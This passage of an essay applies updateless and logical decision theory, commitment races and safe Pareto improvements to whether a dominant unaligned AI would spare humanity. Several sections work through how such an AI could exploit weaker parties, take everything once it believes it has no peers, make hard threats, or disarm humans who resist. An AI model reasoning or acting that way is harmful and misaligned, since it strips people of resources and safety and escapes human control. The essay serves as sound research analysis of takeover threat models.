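Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. If the participant had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing. Nesov rules this out by having her learn of the game only after the coin has landed. He adds that she will never meet Omega again, and that the coin is deterministic, so there is no parallel world in which it landed heads. Paying therefore earns her no reputation, and no other version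 of her collects the $10,000.

An updateless agent still pays. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from, since the chance of heads is zero by the time Omega speaks. It is the probability the participant would have given heads before she heard the result, and an updateless agent keeps using it. At these stakes, paying is the better policy if that probability was above 1/101, or about 1%. With the probability at 0.5, paying is better if Omega has more than a 50.5% chance of predicting her correctly. At 50%, Omega's gift no longer depends on her policy, and she should keep the $100.

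Nesov's participant is asked to pay after receiving nothing, unlike Parfit's traveller in the desert, who was rescued before she had to pay. One reader compared the participant to a man whose neighbour bought him a $100 lottery ticket while he was out. The ticket had an even chance of winning $10,000, but it lost, and the neighbour wants the $100 back. Most people would probably pay, but other readers pointed out that the neighbour will still be living next door and might do the same favour again. An agent without peers has no such reason to pay.

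A symmetric version of the game makes a better case for updatelessness. Omega now asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the participant $10,000 if she would have paid after the other result. Someone who pays in both cases always ends up with $9,900, while someone who ignores what she would have done after the other result refuses both times and ends up with nothing. The updateless policy is better however the coin lands, but only because being willing to pay after one result earns the $10,000 after the other. An agent that has become dominant is in the position of having to pay, with no second game to make up the loss.

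Not every logical decision theory (LDT) recommends paying in counterfactual mugging. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between AI safety researchers and a philanthropic funder, Abram Demski says that functional decision theory may or may not be updateless, and that the version that updates gets counterfactual mugging wrong. An AI might therefore one-box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with its twin, but still refuse to pay once it knows it will not get the reward.

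### Learning that one is alone

Suppose an agent starts out unsure whether it will have peers, then discovers it has none. Beforehand, it might have agreed to treat weaker parties well whatever happened. Should it now honour that agreement?

UDT does not automatically require this. A policy covers every possible observation, so an agent's policy can be to cooperate if it finds peers and take everything if it finds none. Peers would treat this agent as well as one that holds back even when alone, unless they could predict the difference and cared about it.

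Let π be the agent's prior probability of having a peer of this kind, one that would treat it better by an amount *B* for being disposed to spare the weak when alone. Otherwise, sparing the weak lowers the agent's payoff by *C*. An updateless agent spares them when

π*B* > (1 − π)*C*.

If π is 1%, *B* has to be more than 99 times *C*. An agent that updates sets π to zero when it learns that it is alone, and takes everything. An updateless agent keeps using 1%, and may spare the weak for the sake of a peer it now knows does not exist. But if π was negligible to begin with, both agents behave the same way.

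Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* discusses an extreme case of this kind, adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. The last person in the universe has to open one of two transparent boxes, which a predictor prepared before it died. The right-hand box will shower her living room with glitter that will take her hours to clean up. The predictor left the other box empty if it expected her to choose the left-hand box, and otherwise put a bomb in it that would burn her to death. She can see the bomb. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases.

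Judged in advance, always choosing the left-hand box saves the woman hours of cleaning up glitter, at a 10⁻²⁴ risk of death. If death would take fifty years from her, the expected loss is less than a trillionth of a second. Under functional decision theory, she should therefore open the left-hand box even with the bomb in it, though the predictor is dead and she will never meet anyone again. MacAskill takes this as a refutation of the theory. Whether or not he is right, a dominant AI would need similar consistency to honour an old policy that no longer benefited it, though it would usually have less to lose. Anyone who thinks the woman should choose the glitter has some reason to expect a clever AI to abandon its policy too.

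Even a consistently updateless agent needs to know which predictors to take into account. A reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If No-mega turns up with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing has an expected value of $10,000*p*, so refusing is better once *p* is above 33%. Nesov avoids this difficulty by stipulating that Omega is present. An agent that has never met a predictor has to estimate the net share of predictors that reward kindness, just as it would when reasoning about reputation.

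### Why an LDT agent exploits a cooperate-rock

In 2022, Nate Soares argued against the idea that a paperclip maximizer would leave humanity a few stars out of a general spirit of cooperation, a conclusion sometimes drawn by people who know a little about these theories. In his view, an LDT agent does not value cooperation for its own sake, and it cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma only because the other player's move depends on its own.

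Soares illustrates the point with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Omega's little sister puts $1,000 in one box and announces that she has already decided whether to put $1,000,000 in another. Nothing suggests that she predicted the agent's choice, so an LDT agent takes both boxes. Likewise, if its opponent in a prisoner's dilemma is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent defects and gets 3, because the rock would have cooperated anyway. He thinks that humans who release an AI without being able to tell how it will treat them are in the rock's position.

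He allows one exception. Suppose that 10% of the opponents an agent might face are cooperate-rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. The agent then does better by cooperating with the rocks. With the standard payoffs, it gets 2 from every opponent. If it exploited the rocks, it would get 3 from each of them but only 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.2.

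In general, let *x* be the share of opponents that defend rocks in this way, and let the rest be rocks. Sparing the rocks gives the agent *R* every time, while exploiting them gives it *xP* + (1 − *x*)*T* on average. Sparing them is better when

*x*(*R* − *P*) > (1 − *x*)(*T* − *R*).

With the standard payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, both differences are 1, so *x* has to be above one half. Opponents that cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them make no difference, because the agent gets 2 from them either way. But if some opponents refuse to cooperate with any agent that doesn't exploit rocks, then with the same payoffs the defenders have to outnumber the rocks and these opponents combined.

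It is unclear why many agents would be defenders. A defender that turns away an agent for exploiting rocks gets 1, when it could have had 2 by cooperating. It might do this because it cares about the rocks, or because it fears ending up as weak as they are. A purely self-interested defender would have to expect to benefit from being known as a defender, and that benefit depends on what the agents it deals with are like. Soares doubts that the universe is full of defenders. He sees no particular virtue in cooperating with a rock, and says that the way to avoid exploitation is to stop being a rock. His doubt about defenders is a guess about minds that nobody has met, and his only evidence for it is the gains that defenders would forgo.

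Soares also counts opponents by their wealth rather than their number. An opponent matters to a paperclip maximizer in proportion to the paperclips at stake between them, so one rich rock can outweigh a million poor defenders. With the standard payoffs, the agent has reason to cooperate only if the defenders together have more to offer than it could take from the rocks. If humans would otherwise keep half of the universe reachable from Earth, the defenders have to offer more than half of it, and Soares thinks that all the aliens the AI might ever trade with probably would not. One reader replied that this is far from obvious, because an AI's goals might conflict so little with those of the aliens that they could give it a great deal at little loss to themselves.

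The weighting also helps humans in one respect, because the defenders can offer much less if humans ask for less. To protect a single star, they would need to offer only slightly more than a star is worth to the AI. But the AI would have to expect compensation from them and be able to rely on it.

### Wei Dai and Yudkowsky on weaker reasoners

Humans would not be cooperate-rocks if they could predict what a superintelligence would do and respond accordingly. Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed about how good the weaker side's prediction would have to be.

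Their dispute began with an example of Dai's in which intelligence is a handicap. Many players meet at random in an endless series of prisoner's dilemmas. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and his victim loses 10. The players refuse to cooperate with anyone known to have betrayed a cooperator. The results of half the games, chosen seemingly at random, are never published. A player who defects gets 1 more than he would by cooperating, but half the time the others find out and he forgoes 2 in every later round. Ordinary players therefore cooperate as long as their discount factor is at least 0.5.

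Now suppose a few clever players can work out which results will stay secret, and everybody knows who these players are. They defect whenever it is safe. An ordinary player who cooperates with one of them gets 2 half the time and loses 10 half the time, an average of −4. If he defects, he averages 1.5. Unless his discount factor is above roughly 0.85, he does better by defecting, even though other players may then shun him. The ordinary players can therefore end up treating every clever player as a cheat from the start, and the clever players do worse than everyone else.

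Yudkowsky told Dai to retract this. He argued that if defecting in secret were the clever choice, other players could predict it without knowing which rounds were secret. Truly clever players would foresee this and cooperate in secret too. Dai answered that this works only if the ordinary players can simulate the clever ones. If they can't, their moves don't depend on what the clever players decide, so the clever players should defect. He added that a population of clever cooperators would not be stable, because a mutant that defected in secret would do better than the rest.

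Yudkowsky replied that evolution was irrelevant because organisms do not simulate each other. He said that Dai, however, was running a small, simple simulation whenever he concluded that clever players would defect. This suggests that a human's rough idea of how a superior mind reasons could be enough to make cooperation worthwhile for that mind.

Years later, in the discussion of Soares's argument, Dai said this old position implied that humans should be able to cooperate with an unaligned superintelligence in a one-shot dilemma. He thought Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the hope that Soares was attacking. Yudkowsky replied that by a "dumb player" he had meant one that could simulate others faithfully and lacked only the ability to predict which rounds were secret. He had not realized they were talking about humans, and he apologized. Dai pointed to an earlier comment in which Yudkowsky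 had plainly been discussing a game between a clever player and Dai himself.

Yudkowsky and Dai now disagree less than their argument over the old thread suggests. Yudkowsky now says that advanced LDT agents coordinate well with each other but not with humans, and Dai thinks Yudkowsky used to overrate people's ability to predict what such agents will do. Dai's original objection seems correct. Under the standard payoffs, a stronger player has reason to cooperate only if the weaker one matches its move more than 75% of the time. Someone who relies on a general theory that clever agents cooperate will expect cooperation whether or not the AI is going to cooperate. His move then matches the AI's no more often than it would by chance, even if the theory is a good one.

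### How far back to go

An agent that follows UDT chooses its policy from the standpoint of its prior, but the theory does not specify what that prior should contain. What an updateless AI would do for the weak depends mostly on which prior it uses.

Suppose an AI competes with rivals, and it and each rival would spare the losers if and only if the others would have done the same. The inequality for the lone agent then applies, with π replaced by the AI's prior chance of losing. The table shows how much greater the AI's gain from being spared must be than what it gives up by sparing others.

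| Chance of losing, according to the AI's prior | Being spared must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 times the cost of sparing others |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 1% | 99 times |
| 0.0001% | 999,999 times |
| 0 | no value is enough |

An AI that fixed its policy while the contest was still even would honour the bargain on fairly ordinary terms. But if its prior already includes its own victory, it has no possible defeat to insure against and takes everything, which is fully consistent with UDT. Humans count as contenders only while they could still win, and they are party to the bargain only if how they would treat the AI depends on how it would have treated them.

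An agent acting in its own interests won't necessarily apply updateless reasoning to predictions made before it adopted that reasoning. Yudkowsky describes a causal decision theorist that expects to face predictors and can rewrite itself. If it rewrote itself at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, it would reason updatelessly about every prediction that depended on its decisions after that moment, but causally about any prediction made earlier. He finds the result ugly, but the agent has no reason of its own to change it. An AI that became updateless in this way the morning after its victory would have no updateless reason to cooperate with anyone it had defeated the day before.

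Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has similar doubts about his own case. He is sure that one should commit to something like UDT from now on, and is content to judge his decisions from roughly what he knew in 2012. But he does not know whether to go back to 2011, when he was just starting to think about these arguments, or to an idealized version of his first coherent beliefs. He could go back further still, to a standpoint from which he was mostly ignorant of his own values, or even of basic arithmetic. Ignorance of arithmetic is worth considering because a deterministic coin can be a calculation that the participant could have done beforehand.

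One participant in the discussion of Soares's argument thinks a very ignorant prior is the most plausible way for UDT to lead to good outcomes for humans, though he does not call it likely. An agent reasoning from a sufficiently ignorant prior would not know which agent it was. It might turn out to be the dominant AI or one of the humans in its power, so it would choose a policy that was good for both. This is close to Rawls's version of the social contract, except that the agent is supposed to reach the policy through decision theory alone.

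An agent's ignorance of its position protects the weak only if the agent is also ignorant of its goals. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai imagines an AI's algorithm that has access to its own source code and to a string of bits containing all its memories and observations. A paperclip maximizer that sets aside the string no longer knows that it is powerful, but if its code contains its goals, it still knows that it wants paperclips. Without knowing whether it is the AI or a human, it will choose whatever policy yields the most paperclips from either position, and humans will get nothing from it.

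If the agent forgets its goals as well, the result strongly favours humans. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be the AI or any one of eight billion people. It will spare the humans if their total benefit exceeds the AI's loss, which it almost certainly does on any ordinary scale for comparing the two. But the agent needs such a scale, and it could not learn from observation how many paperclips are worth as much as a human life. It also has to justify the equal chances. It could instead weight each position by its wealth, which would favour the AI, or include every possible mind, some of which would want humans gone.

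A more basic difficulty is that an agent that does not know who it is cannot easily know which goals to pursue. A proposal called UDT2 avoids this by giving the ignorant agent the present agent's goals, but then an AI that now values paperclips would still favour them. A critic of the hope for a very ignorant prior adds that an AI would already know what it valued when it faced this choice, and would have no incentive to forget it, because ceasing to favour paperclips would result in fewer of them. The AI might think that agents elsewhere would make the same choice and that it would gain from theirs, but it could act on that correlation directly, without forgetting anything.

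An agent also cannot forget only the convenient facts. In the discussion below the essay, Schmied objects to agents that ignore their own values but still assume that the universe is vast and full of other minds. Physicists learned about the size of the universe by observation, so an agent that set aside everything learned by observation would not know that the universe is vast or whether it had anyone to bargain with.

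Practical versions of UDT stop well short of this. An agent that knows too little cannot work out a policy, and one that never learns cannot find out which decision problem it faces. One proposal lets an agent be updateless about any particular fact for a while but requires it to update on that fact eventually. A long-lived AI that had found no peers would then presumably stop making sacrifices for them at some point. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* discusses another proposal, which lets an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how to set a prior. An AI that had never considered peers could then come to give them some weight, though reflection might equally lead it to give them less. Committing before learning much also carries risks when other agents are doing the same.

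### Whether anything compels the earlier standpoint

An agent that knows it is alone can reply that its former beliefs were mistaken and that it has no reason to keep acting on them. On his blog, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants that if someone can commit herself to taking one box before the predictor examines her, she should. But he thinks her future self then carries out the plan as an automaton, without making a decision. So even if it is useful to bind oneself in advance, it doesn't follow that an unbound agent should act as if it were bound. Parfit raised the same objection to Gauthier's argument, that a disposition can be worth having even when an act it leads to isn't worth doing.

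Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines several arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, meaning that it keeps to an earlier plan against its present preferences. According to some of these arguments, it can be rational not to reconsider a plan once it is made. According to others, it is rational to act as a beneficial way of deliberating requires, even if the agent does not prefer the act itself. A dominant AI could accept the arguments about reconsideration and still reconsider its plans, because becoming dominant is an unusually good occasion to do so.

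Schmied sets the question of rationality aside with what he calls "commitment theory". He proposes that an agent make a single general commitment, rather than a separate one before each situation, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Such an agent behaves much as functional decision theory recommends. The woman with the two boxes can admit that opening the one with the bomb is irrational and still open it, out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied thinks people can bind themselves in this way, as they do when they resolve to get up early, but he leaves open whether anyone could keep the commitment when faced with a bomb.

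Wei Dai objected that this gives up too much. He wants a theory on which an agent should always do what is rational, and he thinks no one should settle for forcing their future selves to be irrational until they have ruled such a theory out. Schmied also doesn't consider commitment theory his full view, but offers it as an easier place to start. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that the full view needs metaphysical claims about what exists, which he believes are true.

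Commitment theory does make the question about a dominant AI more tractable, by turning it into a factual question about whether and when the AI bound itself and whether the bond has held. The general commitment is also less obviously good for an AI than for a person. Schmied says that humans lose nothing by backdating it, since nobody has predicted their earlier selves closely enough for the difference to matter. Developers, however, can copy an AI, run it in test situations and examine its internal workings before it commits itself. A backdated commitment would oblige the AI to honour bargains that depended on those tests, even though it would already have whatever the tests had gained it by the time it could choose whether to commit.

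One argument for ignoring one's observations doesn't require a predictor. Suppose many copies of an agent each ask a yes-or-no question of a separate calculator that is right 99% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. A copy that sees "yes" should be 99% confident. But if it cares about all the copies equally, and treats its choice as evidence of theirs, it will reason that 99% of them will make the same bet if the answer is yes, and only 1% if the answer is no. It then bets as though the odds were 9,801 to 1, when the evidence supports only 99 to 1. Keeping the even prior and counting the copies once gives the right odds. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends updating from this objection, and from the charge that someone could sell updating agents a series of bets that would lose them money overall. Even if the objection succeeds, it applies only to agents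 with copies that choose alike, so an agent that is really alone can update on what it sees without counting anything twice.

An AI that was updateless when it became dominant would also have to choose to stay that way, since nobody could stop it from rewriting itself. A participant in the discussion of open-minded UDT knew of no proof that an updateless agent would approve of its own way of deciding, and suspected that the conjecture was false, even though the theory consists of doing what the agent's earlier self would have wanted. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches first results on when agents that maximize expected utility, including several updateless kinds, would preserve their own properties over time. An agent that reliably preserved its way of deciding would also preserve its prior, and if that prior assigned no probability to peers, its policy would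 be to take everything.

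## Commitment races against counterparts not yet met

Updateless reasoning favours choosing a policy early. An agent that might meet others has a further reason to hurry, because if it commits first, they may have to adapt to it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who all reason this way could rush into commitments they don't yet understand, with disastrous results.

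His simplest example is chicken, the game with the discarded steering wheel. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the game these payoffs:

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If A visibly binds itself to dare, B has to choose between −9 and 1, so B swerves and A gets 5. B could have done the same to A. Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first largely controls what the others do.

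Which agent commits "first" depends on whether either already knew about the other's commitment when it made its own, not on clock time. An agent could bind itself a thousand years before its rival and still be second, if it had predicted what the rival would do and chosen its policy in response.

Two agents can also commit in ignorance of each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard formula for dividing a gain. When they meet many years later, this disagreement locks them into all-out war. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a simpler case in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and neither can check what the other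 has done until it is too late.

Whether A should take the risk depends on how likely a collision is. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B has already bound itself to dare. If A binds itself to dare, it gets −9 against a committed B and 5 against an uncommitted one, which will learn of A's commitment and swerve. Committing is therefore worth 5 − 14*p* on average. If A waits, it gets 1 against a committed B and, if both would otherwise swerve, 3 against an uncommitted one, so waiting is worth 3 − 2*p*. A should then commit if *p* is below one sixth. If an uncommitted B would use the delay to commit itself, waiting is worth only 1, and A should commit if *p* is below about 29%. Two agents that both put *p* at 10% will both commit, each expecting an average of 3.6, and both will get −9.

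### When a counterpart is unlikely

An agent that is certain it is alone is not in a commitment race. If it assigns a small probability π to having a counterpart, the comparison doesn't change, for the same reason that a low chance of meeting an equal didn't change Gauthier's threshold. The agent should still bind itself when *p* is below one sixth, though it has less at stake.

An agent that binds itself can no longer act on what it learns later, which is a drawback even if no other agents exist. If the lost flexibility has value *k*, binding is worthwhile only when π(2 − 12*p*) is greater than *k*. With π at 1% and *p* at 5%, *k* must be below 0.014. An agent that expects to learn a lot should therefore usually wait, unless it can find a commitment that hardly restricts it.

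If an agent's nearest equal is a thousand light years away, even a signal takes a thousand years to arrive, so the agent has plenty of time to think before it commits. But thinking about distant agents could weaken its bargaining position. If it concludes that most of them demand 80% of whatever is to be divided, and then settles for 20%, any of them that foresaw this had good reason to demand 80%. They would have had no such reason if they had expected it never to learn of their demand, or to ignore it.

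*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that this leaves only two deadlines. An agent has to commit before it simulates the others closely enough to read their commitments, and before it becomes too complex for them to read its own. Neither deadline forces it to rush. Its author later became less confident, because an agent might imagine the others accurately without meaning to. Kokotajlo has suggested that an agent in this situation start with a modest commitment to avoid thinking in detail about what rivals might commit to until it has worked out a good way of bargaining. This leaves almost everything else open, so even an agent with a very small π might adopt it.

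### Hard demands

Against a counterpart that adapts to whatever it sees, A does better with a hard demand than with any cooperative commitment. If A visibly binds itself to swerve, B dares and A gets 1. If A binds itself to match whatever B does, B swerves and both get 3. If A binds itself to dare, B swerves and A gets 5.

Logical decision theory doesn't remove this temptation. *ultimatum game*, a LessWrong reference page, describes a game in which a proposer offers a responder part of $10, and both get nothing if she refuses. Suppose the proposer is a causal reasoner who can predict her, and offers must be in whole dollars. An updateless responder can adopt a policy of refusing anything below $9. The proposer predicts that a smaller offer would get him nothing, so he offers $9.

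Some counterparts might refuse to be bullied. If a share *y* of them would yield to a demand for $9 and the rest would refuse, the demand brings in 9*y* dollars on average, while asking for a fair half brings in $5. The demand is better if *y* is above 56%. An agent that has never met any counterparts can only guess at *y*, just as it can only guess how many of them would reward kindness.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect AIs to make more threats than people do. They could bind themselves by changing their own code, and their victims might find it harder to retaliate. They might also care less about reputation, partly because they may not believe they live among other powerful agents who would bully them if they looked weak. An AI with no expected peers fits this last description well. It has few targets for its threats, but also little reason to worry about how they affect its reputation.

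None of this gives the AI a reason to protect weaker parties. A demand on a distant civilization doesn't commit the AI to any particular treatment of people on Earth. A binding promise to keep those people safe might even be a disadvantage, because the civilization could then threaten to harm them if the AI didn't lower its demands.

### Learning and bargaining power

Martín Soto argues that updatelessness does not solve commitment races and can cause them. An agent that responds to what it learns about the other player can always choose its best reply, and so avoid a crash. But if the other player foresees this, he will dare. An agent whose move doesn't depend on what it learns is harder to exploit, but it may crash if its initial beliefs were wrong. Soto thinks agents in such games always face this trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. An agent cannot escape it by learning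 everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned, and others could exploit that too.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no need to fear information, since it responds to each fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but notes that the past self had to decide, using only its prior, which actions should depend on which facts. No rule for deciding this works for every prior. The two agents that each put *p* at 10% could both be perfectly updateless and still crash, because each would have chosen the best policy by its own prior.

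Greater intelligence might not help agents avoid commitment races. A clever enough AI can easily beat a human at Go, but a copy of itself is still as hard to beat as ever. Soto thinks bargaining is similar, because agents that get better at coordinating also get better at finding ways to take a little more. He thinks superintelligences probably won't be able to coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

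An agent without expected peers is badly placed to make this trade-off, because if its guesses about other minds are wrong, it may not find out until it meets one.

### Refusing to reward the first mover

According to Yudkowsky, commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. In the ultimatum game, causal and evidential reasoners accept $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers no more. Yudkowsky's responder would sometimes refuse the $1.

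Suppose a proposer and a responder are splitting $10. The responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer offers her $4 and keeps $6. Always accepting would let him profit from being unfair, but if she refused every offer below $5, two honest people whose ideas of fairness differed by one cent would both get nothing. So she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, which makes his expected payoff slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer. At an acceptance rate of 83%, he expects $4.98 and she expects $3.32.

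By the same reasoning, a responder who gets a low offer of *x* should accept it with a probability below 5/(10 − *x*). The next table compares these limits with how often people accepted such offers in one set of results that *ultimatum game* reports.

| Offer | Acceptance must be below | People who accepted | Proposer's average against these people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | no limit | 96% | $4.80 |
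| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

People refuse the lowest offers much more often than they need to. A proposer facing them would do best with $5, of the offers in the table.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, states the general principle that an agent should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In his example, two agents can get 12 each by cooperating fully and 8 each by not cooperating. One thinks that 12 each is fair. The other honestly thinks that it should get 13 and the first agent 11. They can settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each then does worse than under either idea of fairness, so neither gains by insisting on its own, but both do better than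 8.

Against a responder like this, a proposer gains nothing by committing early to keep $6. The rule also covers a proposer who faces a robot built to refuse anything below $9. He should offer the robot $9 no more than about 55% of the time, since otherwise people would gain by building such robots. The rule does not apply to a field that yields an unfairly small harvest, because nobody designed the field to make demands and refusing the grain would deter no one.

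The remedy can still work if some responders always accept $4. If the others accept it 83% of the time, offering $4 becomes profitable once about 2% of responders always accept. If 10% always accepted, the others could make the offer unprofitable again by lowering their acceptance rate to 81%. But once more than five sixths of responders always accept, the proposer gains by offering $4 even if all the others refuse.

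A harder case is a counterpart that committed without considering how others would respond. A distant civilization might have bound itself to demand $9 long before it thought about whether others would refuse. A policy of refusing would not have deterred it, and refusing now would only lose the remaining dollar. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents should commit to fair terms before looking at each other, but runs into the problem that an agent could do better by making an exception for those who committed in ignorance. Agents would then gain by committing to hard demands in ignorance, and the race could start again. One reply in the discussion is that refusing unfair offers punishes the earlier decision to make oneself inflexible. This requires that whoever made that decision had at least a rough idea that others would refuse, which is plausible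 for a civilization that knew some game theory but not for a very simple agent.

Nobody has derived the remedy from a general decision theory. Wei Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and doubts that it has the kind of solution Yudkowsky expects. Yudkowsky says he was describing properties a solution should have, and admits he doesn't know how to derive one from first principles. Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that properly rational agents would probably handle commitment races well, but worries that an AI might pick up a cruder way of reasoning early in its development and get caught in a race before it could improve. This worry seems right, because an agent planning for strangers needs to predict what they will do, and Yudkowsky's argument is about how agents should respond.

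### The boomerang protocol

Agents could also agree to make commitments more slowly. Under the boomerang protocol, agents commit through a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, and every commitment is tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw, and only the agent that committed later may make its decision depend on the other's.

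In one example, Alice commits to dare, and a second later Bob does the same before he has seen her commitment. In ordinary chicken they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob's sealed decision is to withdraw unless Alice does, and hers is to confirm, so he would swerve. Swerving would ruin his paintwork, a loss of 20, but a further rule lets them improve on this outcome. Bob offers that if Alice stops her car, he will stop his, declare her the braver driver, and pay her 1. Alice then gets 11 instead of 10, and Bob loses 1 instead of 20.

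The protocol requires agreement about who committed first, and it works only if agents find it hard to bind themselves outside the system. Agents that have never been in contact have no such system. According to the proposal, an agent with an existing advantage in making ruthless commitments would oppose the rules. A dominant AI would therefore have to adopt them voluntarily, perhaps before knowing whether it would be the stronger party in a later encounter.

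### Safe Pareto improvements

If agents cannot prevent incompatible commitments, they may still be able to make the resulting conflict less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert with an army or hold back. If both demand it, they go to war and each country gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1.

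The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face a game with the same structure, so they should make demands just as often as before. But when both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries can tell that neither will be worse off even if they don't know these odds.

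Each country needs to see the other's instructions, know that they are binding, and make its own conditional on them. Otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed rival. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relaxes this requirement with commitments that the other side can verify afterwards. Checking afterwards is easier than reading an agent's code in advance, but detecting a broken promise is little use if nobody can punish the agent that broke it.

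Sauerberg and Oesterheld add the possibility of payments. In their version of chicken, the second driver has an extra option, to concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose it unprompted, but it produces a total of 8, while no ordinary outcome produces more than 6, and the players can use the surplus to compensate each other. By committing to suitable payments, they can move every payoff halfway towards 5, so that a crash gives each −2 instead of −9. In randomly generated games, payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common.

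Agents may fail to reach an outcome that is better for all of them if each prefers a different improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses this, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides bargained as usual. If the result is wasteful, it switches to a better outcome, such as the third slot, provided that the other program names the same one.

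DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such agents can guarantee themselves at least the worst payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) sets out what this requires. The agents must commit independently, their commitments must be perfectly credible, and no agent may expect the others to bargain harder because it is willing to renegotiate. Each must also treat its own choice as negligible evidence about the others' choices, or ignore such evidence. An evidential reasoner that expected distant agents to think as it does would not meet this last condition.

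As a precaution, an agent can adopt a surrogate goal before it meets anyone. This is an extra goal that diverts threats away from what its owner values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. If Bob's AI cares just as much about stopping her from burning $100, she can threaten to do that instead. Her threat is as effective as before, but Bob is unharmed if she carries it out. For this to work, Alice has to believe that Bob's AI really cares about stopping her from burning the money.

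Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal and tested them on 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure both worked much better than simple instructions. In the three-step procedure, the model detected the surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and responded to the translation in a fresh context. This procedure had the fewest side effects.

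According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. This gives an agent that expects few peers a reason to make at least one harmless commitment early. The Center also warns that agents might raise their demands if they expected conflict to be less destructive. A surrogate goal protects only what the agent already values, so it would help humans only if the agent valued them.

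### Humanity as a contestant

Humans could easily move first against an AI, as Kokotajlo defines moving first, because an AI trained on human writing would learn what people had vowed to do before it settled on its own policy. But moving first helps only if the second mover loses something by ignoring the commitment.

In the ultimatum game, a refusal destroys the whole $10, but a dominant AI could take the money without asking. If human resistance would destroy an amount *D*, the AI is left with 10 − *D* when it takes everything and 10 − *x* when it avoids resistance by giving humans *x*, so it has no reason to offer more than *D*. If humans could destroy a thousandth of what the AI wanted, threatening to do so could get them at most a thousandth of it, and only if the AI believed the threat. Against an AI that nobody can resist, *D* is zero, and Yudkowsky's graded refusals don't help because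 the AI gets the full $10 whenever humans refuse.

Safe Pareto improvements leave humans in much the same position, because they preserve each side's existing bargaining power. One efficient outcome is that the AI keeps everything, so guaranteeing humans their worst payoff in any efficient outcome guarantees them nothing. Macé and colleagues suggest that two parties on the brink of war over territory could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Humans with no chance of winning the war would also have none in the lottery, so they might avoid the destruction of a war but would still lose the territory.

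If *D* is small but not zero, making a threat could leave humans worse off. An AI that took the threat seriously would compare giving them *D* with disarming them, and disarming them might take fewer resources.

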